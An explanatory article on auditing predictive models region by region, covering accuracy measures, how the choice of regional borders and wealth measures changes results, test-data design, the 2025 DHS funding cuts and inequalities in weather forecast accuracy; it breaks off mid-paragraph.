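# Geographic performance audits of predictive models: how accuracy varies across regions and whether it follows regional wealth

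## What a geographic performance audit tests

A geographic performance audit tests whether a predictive model works as well in one place as in another. The auditor computes a finished model's accuracy separately for each region of a country (or for each country, or for towns and countryside), and usually checks whether accuracy rises or falls with local wealth. The models estimate things like a child's risk of dying, a village's poverty or tomorrow's temperature. Governments, hospitals and aid agencies use these estimates to decide who gets help or a warning.

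A predictive model is a rule for estimating something unknown about a case from known facts. A computer usually derives the rule from past cases, called training data. Each past case includes features, which are the known facts (such as a mother's age and the time since her previous birth), and a label, which records what happened (whether the child lived or died). Developers then try the model on test data, which are cases with known labels that were not used to build it.

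Training and test data are kept separate because a model can fit chance patterns in its training data. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, built models of death after injury from samples of a trial with about 20,000 patients, using four real predictors and ten of random noise. On a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means a perfect ranking, the model built on the whole trial scored 0.815. Models built on small samples and tested on those same samples scored from 0.7 to just under 1.

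### How a national figure hides a region

In this hypothetical example, a ministry has a model that classifies households as poor or not poor. It tests the model on 10,000 households whose status surveyors have already determined.

| Region | Test households | Sorted correctly | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coast | 7,000 | 6,580 | 94% |
| Plain | 2,500 | 2,250 | 90% |
| Hills | 500 | 300 | 60% |
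| Whole country | 10,000 | 9,130 | 91.3% |

In the Hills, the model does little better than a coin toss, which would get about half the households right, yet the ministry would probably be happy with the national accuracy of 91.3%. The national figure barely reflects the failure in the Hills because it weights each region's accuracy by its share of the test data. If the model had reached 90% in the Hills, the national figure would have been 92.8%, only 1.5 points higher. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) gives an extreme example in which a model gets all 90 test cases from one group right and all 10 from another wrong, for an overall accuracy of 90%.

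The weights come from the test data, which may not match the population. If surveyors skip remote villages, the Hills count for even less in the average, or are left out of it entirely.

### The measures

The share of correct predictions is easy to understand but is a poor measure for rare events. Where 3 in 100 children die before the age of five, a rule that predicts survival for every child is right 97% of the time but identifies none of the children who die. Auditors therefore rely on other measures.

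AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, also called the c statistic) is the probability that the model assigns a higher risk to a random person who has the outcome than to a random person who does not. For example, a model might predict risks of 0.30 and 0.10 for two children who died, and 0.20, 0.05 and 0.02 for three who survived. There are six pairs of a child who died and a child who survived, and the child who died has the higher predicted risk in all of them except 0.10 against 0.20, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Tied pairs count as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

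Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about one in ten children with a predicted risk of 10% will die. The model ranks the five children fairly well, but their predicted risks add up to only 0.67 deaths, a third of the two that occurred. Dividing every risk by 100 would make the calibration far worse but leave the AUROC at 0.83, because the order would not change. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) make the same point with a cancer model in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*. After such a division, even a woman at extreme risk would be told not to have advanced surgery, although the AUROC would be the same.

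Other measures suit outcomes that are quantities, such as income or temperature:

- R-squared is the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions explain. It is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model no better than giving every place the average.
- Root mean square error (RMSE) is the typical size of an error in the outcome's own units. The auditor squares the errors, averages them and takes the square root, so large misses weigh heavily: errors of 1, 1 and 4 degrees give an RMSE of about 2.4 degrees, against a plain average of 2.
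- Correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together. Rank correlation does the same for their order.

These audits can use correlation both to measure a model's accuracy, by comparing predicted with surveyed wealth, and to measure how closely accuracy is related to wealth across regions.

A national AUROC can also hide regional failure when no region is small, because it can be higher than the AUROC in every region. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 children die on the Coast and 50 of every 1,000 in the Hills, and a model's only input is the region, so it gives every Coast child a risk of 1% and every Hills child 5%. The model is perfectly calibrated in both regions, but it cannot tell apart any two children from the same region, so its AUROC within each is 0.5. Pooling 1,000 children from each region raises the AUROC to 0.67, because the model correctly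 ranks most pairs of a child who died and a child who survived when the two come from different regions. A similar problem occurs with satellite poverty maps, which estimate wealth from images. Aiken, Rolf and Blumenstock (2023), in *Fairness and representation in satellite-based poverty maps*, found that national accuracy in ten countries overstated accuracy within urban areas, rural areas or both.

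### The steps of an audit

1. Divide the test data by region. The auditor needs to know where each test case comes from, and has to settle on the regions before looking at the results.
2. Recompute accuracy in each region, with the model unchanged. This is stratified re-evaluation, and it produces a table like the one above.
3. Ask whether the differences exceed chance. With 500 test households, an accuracy of 60% carries a margin of about 4 points either way, so the gap between the Hills and the Coast is real. With 20 households the same 60% would fit a true accuracy anywhere from about 40% to about 80%.
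4. Compare the regional figures with regional wealth. Fahim, Huq and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Validation Changes the Apparent Public-Health Utility of Under-Five Mortality Prediction*, for instance, correlated their model's AUROC in each of Bangladesh's eight divisions with the division's average wealth. A wealth gradient can run either way, and a handful of regions proves little: three regions fall into perfect order by wealth, up or down, one time in three by luck alone.
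5. Explain the gap. Perhaps few Hills households were in the training data. Perhaps a tin roof marks a poor family on the Coast and an ordinary one in the Hills. Or perhaps poverty there depends on things that no survey question captures, in which case no model built on that survey would do much better.
6. Decide what follows. The ministry might adjust the model's outputs for the Hills, collect more data and retrain, or keep the model out of the region. It might also go on using it, if the alternative is a local official's guess and the guess is worse.

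The last two steps require knowledge that the test data do not contain, and many published studies stop at the second or fourth step.

Medical statisticians use a similar method called geographic validation, in which they test a model on patients from a new location. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (2023) argues that one good result in a new place does not make a model valid everywhere, and that researchers should test across many locations and over time. A geographic audit follows that advice and also tests whether accuracy follows regional wealth.

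### Who runs them

Developers are best placed to run a geographic audit because they hold the data, know the model's parts and can act on what they find. Collins and colleagues describe a model that predicts which COVID-19 patients will deteriorate. Its developers left out each of nine UK regions in turn, rebuilt the model on the other eight and tested it on the missing one. The AUROC was very steady, staying between 0.75 and 0.77. Strictly speaking, this tests the method for building the model, since each region is tested on a slightly different version. But developers seldom publish such tests, as Barocas and colleagues note, and readers may doubt a good result from a team that tests its own model.

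Outside researchers are more credible than insiders but usually have less access. Often they can only give a system inputs and record its outputs, and some systems have no public outputs. Weather models are easier to audit because both forecasts and observations are available. *SAFE* (Masi and Balestriero, 2025) split the errors of several weather models by country, world region and income group without running the models.

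The third party is the agency that uses the model, or its funder. It has the authority to demand data and the most direct reason to want an answer, but it doesn't always have a reason to share that answer. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) describes an audit of a Latin American model that scored 3.9 million children for risk. A ministry commissioned the audit at the prompting of the system's international funder. The auditors delivered their report in March 2020, and the commissioning institutions never released it.

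Barocas and colleagues avoid the word "audit" for accuracy tests of this kind because in other industries an audit is an official examination, with agreed duties on each side, that covers procedures and documents as well as results. Their caution is reasonable, since a geographic performance audit is narrower. A model could pass one and still fail on privacy, security or several other criteria.

### Equal accuracy, equal outcomes, equal benefit

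People often confuse three questions about a model: whether it is equally accurate in every region, whether people in different regions end up equally well off once it is in use, and whether using it helps each region by the same amount.

In the earlier example, 10 children per 1,000 die on the Coast and 50 per 1,000 in the Hills. Suppose a model ranks children by risk equally well in both regions, and health workers visit the families it ranks as most at risk. If the visits prevent 5 deaths per 1,000 in each region, the benefit is equal, but 5 children per 1,000 still die on the Coast and 45 in the Hills. If the Hills have no passable road and the visits never happen there, deaths fall to 5 per 1,000 on the Coast and stay at 50 in the Hills, even though the model is just as accurate as before. Equal outcomes would require the programme to prevent 40 more deaths per 1,000 in the Hills than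 on the Coast, which better ranking alone could not achieve.

Rajkomar, Hardt and colleagues (2018), in *Ensuring Fairness in Machine Learning to Advance Health Equity*, make these distinctions for hospitals. They treat equal benefit as the weak form of equal outcomes; the strong form also requires the gap between groups to narrow. They give several reasons why equal accuracy may not bring either. The treatment that follows a prediction may work less well for one group. Clinicians who know that a model is weak for some patients may watch those patients more closely to compensate. Forcing accuracy to be equal also has drawbacks. Lowering the alarm threshold for one group detects more of its true cases but also raises more false alarms, which staff may learn to ignore.

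They also distinguish equal allocation, which is whether each group gets its share of the resources a model is used to allocate. In one of their hypothetical cases, a hospital predicts which patients could go home soonest, so that it can send them case managers to prevent delays. If patients from poor postcodes tend to stay longer, the model directs case managers towards patients from rich ones, even if its predictions are perfectly accurate.

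An audit therefore answers the question about accuracy but provides only evidence on the other two. In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) go further and argue that fairness depends on how a model's use affects people and is not a property of the model itself. They also show that even the best possible model will generally score differently in groups whose circumstances differ, so a regional gap is a reason to look further but does not by itself show that a model is unfair.

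### Why low-resource settings raise the stakes

In a poor region, a prediction may determine whether people get something they cannot easily get elsewhere. Aiken and colleagues list Togo, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Malawi among the places where satellite-based poverty maps have guided social assistance, and a family that the map misses may have no other programme to turn to. Weather forecasts matter most where livelihoods depend on the weather, yet idw's *Weather Forecasts Are Significantly Less Accurate in Poorer Countries* (2026) reports that a seven-day forecast in a rich country is on average more accurate than a next-day forecast in a poor one.

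The models also tend to be developed with data from other regions. *Artificial Intelligence for Neonatal and Perinatal Mortality Prevention*, a 2026 review of models that predict deaths around birth, found that 69.6% of studies used data from Europe and North America, while Latin America and Sub-Saharan Africa together supplied fewer than 15% of the training datasets. *Discriminative performance of externally validated dementia risk prediction models*, also a 2026 review, found no dementia models that had been tested on new patients in a low-income setting. The evidence needed to tell whether the models work well in these places does not exist.

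Independent audits are also scarce. Galdon Clavell and Magaard count fewer than twenty published independent audits and assessments of working systems across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, and South and Southeast Asia in ten years, against 234 known public-sector algorithms in Latin America alone. Their publisher, the Eticas Foundation, carries out such audits and would gain from more of them, but the count is so low that a few missed cases would hardly matter. One system they examined scored 16- and 17-year-olds every month, although its developers had left that age group out of both training and testing. Local staff may be unable to notice such problems. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, suggests that the pressure to defer to a model is probably greatest where there are few specialists and many patients, which is also where the means of detecting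 its failures are least developed.

The same shortages weaken the audit. Regions with patchy records of deaths or incomes supply few test cases, so the margin of error is widest where an accuracy estimate is most needed.

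## Choosing the regions, the wealth measure and the test data

An auditor has to decide which areas to compare, how to measure their wealth and which cases to test the model on. Each choice can change the result even though the model stays the same.

### How borders change the result

Suppose a country has four districts with 100 test households in each. A model classifies each household as poor or not poor, and a survey gives each district an average wealth score from 0 to 100.

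| District | Accuracy | Wealth |
|---|---|---|
| Northwest | 90% | 40 |
| Southwest | 80% | 80 |
| Northeast | 70% | 40 |
| Southeast | 80% | 40 |

The rich district scores 80% and the three poor ones average 80%, so accuracy is not linked to wealth overall across the four districts. But the ministry may want figures for two larger regions, and the districts can be combined in several ways.

| Border | First region | Second region | Apparent result |
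|---|---|---|---|
| West / East | 85%, wealth 60 | 75%, wealth 40 | Accuracy rises with wealth |
| North / South | 80%, wealth 40 | 80%, wealth 60 | No gap |
| Northwest / the rest | 90%, wealth 40 | 77%, wealth 53 | Accuracy falls with wealth |

The model made the same 400 predictions in every row. A statistic for an area depends on where the borders run and how large the areas are, which geographers call the modifiable areal unit problem. Politicians exploit it when they gerrymander, or draw electoral districts to favour their own party.

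One remedy is to test many partitions. Xie, He and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness by “Where”*, used satellite images to map crops across about 6,700 square kilometres of California. They laid 24 grids over the area, the finest five by five, and for each grid measured how far the model's accuracy in a typical cell was from the average. Summed over all the grids, the deviation was 1.38 for the ordinary model. Training the model for even accuracy across one grid of four strips lowered the total only to 1.36, so a model that passes an audit on one partition may be nearly as uneven as before on the others. Training it for even accuracy on all the grids in turn lowered the total to 1.09, with almost no change in overall accuracy.

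A developer could also exploit the problem deliberately. In *Sailing in the Location-Based Fairness-Bias Sphere*, He, Xie and colleagues (2022) trained models to be about equally accurate across the cells of one or more chosen grids but uneven across a four-by-four grid. In each round of training they used only the cells where both aims required the same change to the model. Overall accuracy stayed similar, so neither the overall figure nor an audit on the chosen grids would have revealed the bias. This became harder as they added more chosen grids, and in some runs accuracy across the four-by-four grid ended up more even than in an ordinary model. A developer who knows which regions an auditor will use could do the same, so it makes sense to test several partitions and keep at least one secret.

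### Alternatives to administrative units

Most audits still use provinces or districts because officials run programmes by district, statistics offices publish wealth figures by district, and surveys often can't support estimates for smaller areas. *Micro-Estimates of Wealth for all Low- and Middle-Income Countries* (Chi, Fang and colleagues, 2021) reports that government surveys in Togo gave representative poverty estimates only for the country's five regions.

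Where test cases have exact locations, an auditor can search for the places in which a model behaves unusually. Sacharidis, Giannopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Spatial Fairness*, adapted a method that epidemiologists use to find disease clusters:

1. List many candidate areas, such as squares of different sizes around population centres.
2. For each area, compare two explanations of the data: one success rate everywhere, or one rate inside the area and another outside. The ratio of their likelihoods measures how much better the second explanation fits.
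3. Keep the area with the largest ratio.
4. Simulate many worlds in which the cases stay where they are but every case has the same chance of success, and find the largest ratio in each.
5. If the real ratio would be among the very largest in the simulated worlds, reject the idea that location makes no difference, and report the areas responsible.

The simulation is needed because a search through thousands of areas will always find some that look bad by chance. Sacharidis and colleagues criticise Xie and colleagues' averaged score for not guarding against this. They built one dataset of 10,000 outcomes with no regional difference and another in which the left half had twice as many good outcomes as the right. The second dataset got the fairer score (0.043 against 0.052, where lower is fairer) because the first had many cells with few outcomes and extreme results.

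The averaged score had the same weakness on real data. Among about 206,000 US mortgage applications to Bank of America, 62% of which succeeded, it flagged cells like one in Iowa where all five applications were refused. The scan flagged part of northern California, where 84% of almost 8,000 applications succeeded. In a test closer to a performance audit, the team scanned a model that classified crimes in Los Angeles as serious or not. The model recognised 58% of serious crimes across the city but only 51% of the almost 3,000 in one Hollywood cell.

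A scan reduces the modifiable areal unit problem but does not remove it, because the auditor still chooses the candidate areas. The areas it finds may also have no wealth statistics and no official responsible for them. A scan is therefore better for finding a local failure than for testing for a wealth gradient.

Both approaches assign each person to one place, usually home, although many people live in one district and work in another. *Assessing Predictive Models for Fairness Based on Activity-Space Patterns* (Lettich, Nascimento and colleagues, 2026) instead groups people by the combination of places where they regularly spend time. In its hypothetical example, a lender approves 40% of applicants who frequent a certain place of worship, a discount supermarket and a particular residential block, and 60% of everyone else, a gap that would not show up in any single district. The method performed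 well on thousands of synthetic datasets, but it compares the model's decisions rather than its accuracy, and it needs records of people's movements, which few auditors in poor countries could obtain or should hold.

The auditor should fix the regional units before seeing the results. Jafta, Fabris-Rotelli and colleagues (2026), in *A fairness threshold is not a portable standard*, apply the same principle to audits of decisions such as loan approvals. They want the regulator to declare in advance how much regional variation a fair system may show, and at what spatial scale. In their simulated cities, an audit that allowed for no legitimate variation wrongly flagged 15.9% of fair systems, against an intended 5%. A cut-off borrowed from another city wrongly flagged up to 21%. The declaration is a value judgement that outcome data cannot settle, and anyone who makes it after seeing the results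 can tune it to get the verdict they want, just as they could by redrawing regional borders.

### Measuring a region's wealth

In low- and middle-income countries, the usual measure of wealth is the wealth index of the Demographic and Health Surveys (DHS), a programme of standardised household surveys. Few households there have a payslip, so interviewers ask what the household owns and what its home is like. *A Comparative Analysis of Wealth Index Predictions in Africa* (Karsai, Kertész and Espín-Noboa, 2024) describes a set of 15 questions on topics such as electricity, refrigerators, cars, water supply, toilets and building materials. Statisticians combine the answers by principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum that varies most across households. Possessions that tend to occur together, such as a television and a refrigerator, get large weights. The auditor then averages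 the scores of a region's households.

The index is relative because its weights come from the survey itself. A score of 0.5 in one country's 2011 survey and 0.5 in its 2022 survey can describe quite different standards of living. If one household in ten owned a phone in the first survey and nearly all did in the second, owning a phone would go from a strong sign of wealth to almost no sign. Dividing households into five equal groups is also a relative measure, because a fifth of them will always be in the poorest group, however much the country has grown. An auditor can use the index to rank regions within one survey, but pooling several survey years can mix real differences in wealth with changes in how it is measured.

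Comparing urban and rural households raises a similar difficulty. Access to piped water may depend on whether a utility serves the street rather than on a household's wealth, and an index may give a farming family's land and cattle much less weight than a television. An index weighted towards urban goods will rate some comfortable farmers as poor. The DHS now calculates separate urban and rural scores and then puts them on a common scale, which reduces the problem but relies on a statistical adjustment.

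The International Wealth Index avoids some of this by applying the same weights to 12 household characteristics everywhere, giving a score from 0 to 100 that is comparable across countries and years. Karsai and colleagues report correlations of 0.93 to 0.99 between it and the relative index, so switching should rarely change the order of a country's regions much. But in a country with only eight divisions, such as Bangladesh, even a small change in how wealth is measured can matter.

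Regional GDP per head is available for many richer countries, but it measures what a region produces, not what its residents own. A mining district may have a very high GDP per head and poor inhabitants, because the profits go elsewhere. Commuters also distort the measure, because their output is counted where they work. National income groups, such as the World Bank's four classes, are convenient for global audits such as Masi and Balestriero's, but they are even cruder. They put everyone in a country in the same class, and that class can change from one year to the next.

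Using different wealth measures also makes countries hard to compare. Aiken and colleagues used the DHS index in seven countries, household income in the United States, their own asset index in Mexico and estimated consumption in India. Poverty maps of India and Kenya may therefore differ in accuracy partly because the Indian map predicts consumption and the Kenyan map predicts assets.

### When the wealth figures come from a model

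Where no survey exists, an auditor may want to use wealth estimates from satellite images and phone data. Chi and colleagues produced such estimates for about 19.1 million grid squares, each 2.4 km across, in 135 countries. They trained their model on DHS interviews with almost 1.5 million households in 56 countries. When checked against independent data, the model explained 72% of the variation in wealth across 979 census areas in 15 countries. Across single grid squares, it explained 76% in Togo and 50% in Nigeria.

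Other maps of this kind give conflicting estimates. Karsai and colleagues compared two that use the International Wealth Index, one of them from Espín-Noboa's team. For Uganda, both maps used surveys from the same years and each covered roughly 27,500 places, yet the average score was 22 on one and 42 on the other. Any errors in a map would carry over into an audit that used it to measure wealth.

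The problem is worse if the auditor uses a poverty map's own estimates to audit that map. Suppose it covers four villages:

| Village | Surveyed wealth | Estimated wealth | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 40 | +10 |
| B | 50 | 40 | −10 |
| C | 50 | 60 | +10 |
| D | 70 | 60 | −10 |

When the villages are sorted by estimated wealth, the map looks unbiased because the errors of the two "poor" villages (A and B) cancel out, as do those of the two "rich" ones. Sorting by surveyed wealth shows that the map overestimates the poorest village's wealth by 10 points and underestimates the richest village's by 10. Regression models normally make this error because they pull uncertain estimates towards the average, and the circular audit would miss it. A second map does not fully solve the problem if both maps were trained on the same DHS interviews, because they may share the same mistakes. A census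 or a separate survey is safer.

A satellite estimate of wealth is less of a problem when the audited model does something unrelated, such as forecasting rain. Errors in the estimate then mostly add noise to the comparison with wealth, though they could still bias it if a shared factor, such as persistent cloud, reduced the accuracy of both models.

### What counts as urban

Audits often compare urban with rural areas, either alongside or instead of comparing rich with poor ones. No natural line separates urban from rural areas, and national population thresholds for a town have ranged from 200 people in Denmark to 50,000 in Japan. India's census definition of a town requires at least 5,000 people, a density of 400 per square kilometre and three-quarters of male workers employed outside farming. In 2020 the UN Statistical Commission endorsed a common method, the Degree of Urbanisation, which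 classifies areas by population size and density. It defines a city as a cluster of adjoining one-kilometre squares with at least 1,500 people each and 50,000 in total.

Aiken and colleagues used each survey's own urban and rural labels. In India, that gave them 522,344 rural areas, which they merged into 59,832 so that each was large enough to analyse, and only 3,524 urban areas, many of them very extensive. The correlation between wealth and being urban was about 0.3 in India, against 0.5 to 0.8 in the eight other low- and middle-income countries. They suggest that the Indian definitions may explain part of the difference. If a survey classes a poor settlement at the edge of a city as rural, the urban group becomes more uniformly rich and the rural group gains households that look urban from space. An auditor who finds an urban–rural gap should therefore check whether it remains under a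 second definition of urban and rural.

### Which test data answer which question

A random split holds out some cases from every region, which tests how well the model predicts for places between those surveyed, in the same period. Holding out whole regions tests how well it might do somewhere with no training data. Holding out later years tests how well it might do after launch, when prices, clinics and families have changed. A ministry that trains a model on old surveys and uses it on this year's births needs to test on later years. Fahim and colleagues examined the difference between random and later test data for child deaths in Bangladesh.

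Random splits can overstate accuracy when cases come in groups. A DHS cluster, which is a village or neighbourhood, typically contains 25 to 30 households. If the auditor splits households at random, households from the same cluster end up in both the training and test data, and the model can score well partly by picking up on features specific to that cluster. Keeping each cluster entirely in one set prevents this. But nearby clusters also resemble each other, so the model may still score well in a region with many surveyed clusters simply because each test cluster has a training cluster close by.

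Researchers disagree about how to handle this resemblance. Ploton, Mortier and colleagues (2020), in *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models*, modelled forest biomass in central Africa. With random splits, their model seemed to explain more than half of the variation, but it explained almost none under spatial cross-validation, which keeps test cases away from the training cases. They concluded that maps tested in the usual way look much more accurate than they are.

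Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021) reject that remedy in *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*. They define a map's accuracy as its average error over all the land it covers, and argue that it should be estimated from test points drawn at random from the whole area. Spatial cross-validation tests the model only at a distance from its training data, although much of the map may lie close to training points. In their experiment with biomass maps, its estimates were further from the true accuracy than those from ordinary random splitting. They acknowledge that random splitting also fails when the data are strongly clustered, and recommend collecting a new random sample.

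The two sides are mostly estimating different things. Aiken and colleagues cite Wadoux and colleagues in defence of their random splits, arguing that governments would use such maps in countries that already have survey data. That is reasonable for a national accuracy figure, since the DHS draws its clusters at random. The defence is weaker for a region with no survey data, where the model has to predict far from its training data. Chi and colleagues tried random splits, spatially separated splits and splits that held out whole countries, and their model explained between 56% and 70% of the variation in wealth, depending on the split. An audit should report results from the split that matches the intended use, and ideally from a second split to show how much the results depend on that choice.

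### Weights, shifted locations and missing labels

Surveys such as the DHS interview disproportionately many households in some areas so that small groups have enough data, and they supply weights to correct for this. Suppose a region is 80% rural, but surveyors interviewed 500 households in its towns and 500 in its villages. If the model is right for 90% of the urban households and 70% of the rural ones, its unweighted accuracy is 80%, but its accuracy for the region's population is 74%. The same weights are needed to calculate the region's average wealth.

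The DHS also shifts the published location of each cluster to protect respondents' privacy. Urban clusters move by up to 2 km and rural ones by up to 5 km, except for 1% of rural clusters, which move by up to 10 km. These shifts have little effect on results for a province, but they matter a great deal on a grid of 2.4 km squares, where the published point may lie several squares from the real village. They can also make a satellite model appear less accurate in rural areas even if it is equally good in urban and rural ones, because the larger rural shifts may mean that more of its images show the wrong place. Researchers can reduce this problem by averaging the image over a wider area, but doing so loses local detail.

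Some regions have no labels. The DHS survey of Nigeria that Chi and colleagues used reached households in only 13.8% of the country's wards, its smallest administrative units. They estimated the likely error in every grid square, including the unsurveyed ones, and found larger errors far from surveyed areas. But such estimates are a poor substitute for testing because, according to Karsai and colleagues, they explained on average only 9% of the variation in the actual errors. An audit should mark these regions as untested, since readers may assume that the average applies there too if they are left off the map.

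### The state of the DHS programme

Many of these audits depend on the DHS, which came close to collapse in 2025. The US Agency for International Development had been its main funder for 40 years, and the American company ICF runs it. Early that year the Trump administration cancelled a $236.8 million contract due to run until 2029 and halted more than two dozen surveys, according to Devex's *Demographic and Health Surveys reemerge with Gates funds after Trump cut*.

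The DHS Program survived in a smaller form. It lists a three-year emergency grant from the Gates Foundation, which began in July 2025 and supports the website, the free data archive and some surveys. PRB's *Charting a Path Forward for the Demographic and Health Surveys Program* (2026), reporting on a panel that May, puts the grant at $39 million and reports another $4 million from Bloomberg Philanthropies. At that point 15 surveys were under way and six new datasets had appeared in six months, but some countries were still seeking funding. Abdel Ghany (2026), in evidence to a UK parliamentary committee that August, nevertheless describes the original programme as having ended in 2025, after more than 450 surveys in over 90 countries.

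In late 2026, auditors can still download the old surveys and some new ones, but they can't count on another round in every country. This is a particular problem for testing models on later years, which requires a new survey with comparable questions. The poorest countries rely on the DHS most. It supplied 57% of the data on under-five deaths behind the UN's 2024 population estimates for the least developed countries, against 16% worldwide. A UN task force plans to report on long-term arrangements in March 2027, and the Gates grant ends in 2028. If each country has to run its own survey, Mark Mather of PRB expects the better-resourced ones to continue while others drop out.

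## How the accuracy measure decides which regions look worse

An auditor can choose between two reasonable accuracy measures that rank the same regions in opposite orders, so a model can seem more accurate in rich places on one measure and in poor places on the other. Weather forecasts are a good example because they cover the whole world every day and several teams have compared their accuracy with national income.

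### Raw error and skill

RMSE measures raw error. A skill score instead compares the model with a simple rival forecast:

skill = 1 − (mean squared error of the model ÷ mean squared error of the rival)

A common rival is the local average. A perfect model scores 1, a model no better than its rival scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. If the rival always predicts the local average, its mean squared error is the square of the local spread (the standard deviation of the temperature). Here are two invented regions:

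| Region | Temperature spread | Model's RMSE | Skill score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tropical | 1.5 degrees | 1.2 degrees | 1 − 1.44/2.25 = 0.36 |
| Mid-latitude | 6 degrees | 2 degrees | 1 − 4/36 = 0.89 |

The tropical forecast is closer to the truth, but it improves much less on a guess based on the local climate. If the tropical region is poor and the mid-latitude one rich, accuracy falls with wealth when measured by raw error and rises with wealth when measured by skill. To match a skill of 0.89, the tropical forecast would need an RMSE of 0.5 degrees.

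The right measure depends on what the audit is for. A farmer whose seedlings die above a certain temperature needs to know the raw error, or how many degrees the forecast might be off by. A government deciding whether a forecasting service is worth paying for needs something closer to skill, or how much the forecasts add to what people already know. In a place where every day is about 30 degrees, a forecast of 30 degrees is accurate but adds little to what people already know.

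Skill also depends on the baseline forecast the model is compared with. Suppose the mid-latitude spread of 6 degrees includes the swing from winter to summer, and the spread around the usual temperature for the date is only 4 degrees. If the baseline is the usual temperature for the date, the model's skill drops from 0.89 to 0.75. Forecasters also use persistence as a baseline, which predicts that tomorrow will be like today. If the correlation between one day's temperature and the next is 0.7, persistence has a mean squared error of 0.6 times the square of the spread. In the tropical region that is 1.35, slightly below the model's 1.44, so the model's skill is 0.36 against the local average but −0.07 against persistence. In the mid-latitude region its skill against persistence would still be 0.81.

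R-squared compares a model's errors with the errors from always predicting the average of the test data, so it is lower where the data vary less, even if the model's errors are the same size. This is one reason a satellite poverty map can have a lower R-squared within urban or rural areas than across a whole country.

### Three audits of weather forecasts

Masi and Balestriero measured the raw error of forecasts that six AI models made for 2020, a year none of the models had trained on. They evaluated air temperature roughly 1.5 km up and a measure of pressure patterns higher in the atmosphere, at 12-hour steps up to ten days ahead. They assigned each square of a 1.5-degree grid to the World Bank income group of its country and computed the RMSE for each group.

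In forecasts 12 hours ahead, four of the six models did worst in low-income territories, apart from a negligible exception for one of them. From 48 hours ahead, every model's error rose with national income, and the gap between income groups widened as forecasts reached further ahead. In temperature forecasts by Google DeepMind's GraphCast, the difference between the best and worst income groups was 0.06 degrees at 12 hours, 0.2 at three days, 1.4 at seven days and 2.1 at ten days. Masi and Balestriero describe this as a bias against high-income countries.

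The gap probably grows more because of the weather than because of the models. A forecast loses information at longer range until it is no better than the local average. In the invented regions above, always forecasting the local average gives an error of 1.5 degrees in the tropical region and 6 degrees in the mid-latitude one. At long range, raw error therefore mostly measures how variable the local weather is, and much of the rich world's land lies outside the tropics, where the weather varies more.

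This also complicates comparisons between models. A model that has lost all information but still predicts realistic swings is typically off by about 1.4 times the local spread, while one that hedges towards the average is off by 1.0 times. Hedging therefore narrows the gap in degrees between calm and changeable regions without adding any information about either. FuXi, a Chinese model, had by far the smallest gaps in forecasts for about a week ahead or longer, but these figures don't separate the effect of better forecasts from that of more cautious ones.

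In *Global inequalities in weather forecasts*, Linsenmeier and Shrader (2026) found the opposite. They examined forecasts from 1985 to 2020 by the global physical model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). idw reports that they compared these with observed weather, mainly for short-term temperature but also for rain and surface pressure. Forecasts were more accurate in richer countries at every range from one to seven days. As mentioned earlier, they also found that a seven-day forecast in a rich country is more accurate than a next-day one in a poor country.

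That last comparison makes little sense in raw degrees, since errors grow with the length of the forecast and Masi and Balestriero found larger errors in richer countries at seven days. It makes sense on a relative measure, which compares the error with how much the local weather varies. If the RMSE in the invented mid-latitude region grew from 2 degrees to 4 after a week, the skill would still be 0.56, well above the 0.36 of the one-day tropical forecast. The two audits also differ in their forecasting models, their years and the height of the temperatures they cover, so the measure may not be the only reason their results differ.

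A relative measure is also biased, because it makes a region look worse when its weather is hard to predict. Short-term forecasting is harder in the tropics, where many low-income countries lie. Linsenmeier and Shrader estimate that geography alone accounts for about two-thirds of the worldwide variation in accuracy, so weather services could not have prevented most of the gap between regions.

The rest has partly to do with equipment. *Global inequalities in weather forecasts* reports that poorer countries have fewer weather stations on land and fewer radiosondes (instruments carried up through the atmosphere by balloons), and that the equipment they do have reports less often. A forecast starts from an estimate of the present weather, so missing observations make that estimate less accurate. The statistical analysis suggests that these gaps explain part of the variation in accuracy, though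 a correlation between countries can't prove how much accuracy a new station would add. About 76% of high-income countries submit official forecasts for their capitals to the World Meteorological Organization, compared with 19% of low-income countries, which Linsenmeier and Shrader use as a rough sign of institutional capacity. Forecasts have improved in every income group since the 1980s, but the gap between rich and poor countries has narrowed only modestly.

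A third audit looked at improvement rather than accuracy. Olivetti and Messori (2025), in *Whose weather is it?*, compared ECMWF's AI model, AIFS, with its high-resolution physical model, HRES. For each point on a global grid they asked whether AIFS had the lower RMSE, and then applied two tests of fairness:

1. AIFS should beat HRES at the same share of points in low-, middle- and high-income areas.
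2. Once latitude, longitude and elevation are taken into account, neither GDP nor population density should help to predict where AIFS wins. They tested this with a logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of a win, for temperature, wind speed and extremes of heat, cold and wind.

*Whose weather is it?* concludes that AIFS was better across most regions and groups but did not fully meet either test. On average, AIFS worked best in densely populated areas with high incomes.

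This approach can find a wealth gradient in the gains from a new model even where the old model's accuracy had none. However, it counts wins and ignores how much the error changes at each point. If AIFS cuts the error by 0.01 degrees at 90 of a region's 100 points and raises it by a full degree at the other 10, it wins at 90% of the points, but the average error rises by about 0.09 degrees.

The finding also looks fragile. Ben Bouallègue, Janoušek and Olivetti (2025), in *Does better mean better forecasts for everyone?*, repeated the exercise at ECMWF for surface temperature in the summer of 2025. They calculated the share of grid points where AIFS beat the physical model across a hemisphere's mid-latitudes, and the same share within four subsets (land, flat ground, high-GDP areas and urban areas). They then divided each subset's share by the overall share. For instance, if AIFS did better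 at 70% of all points and 63% of high-GDP points, the factor would be 0.9.

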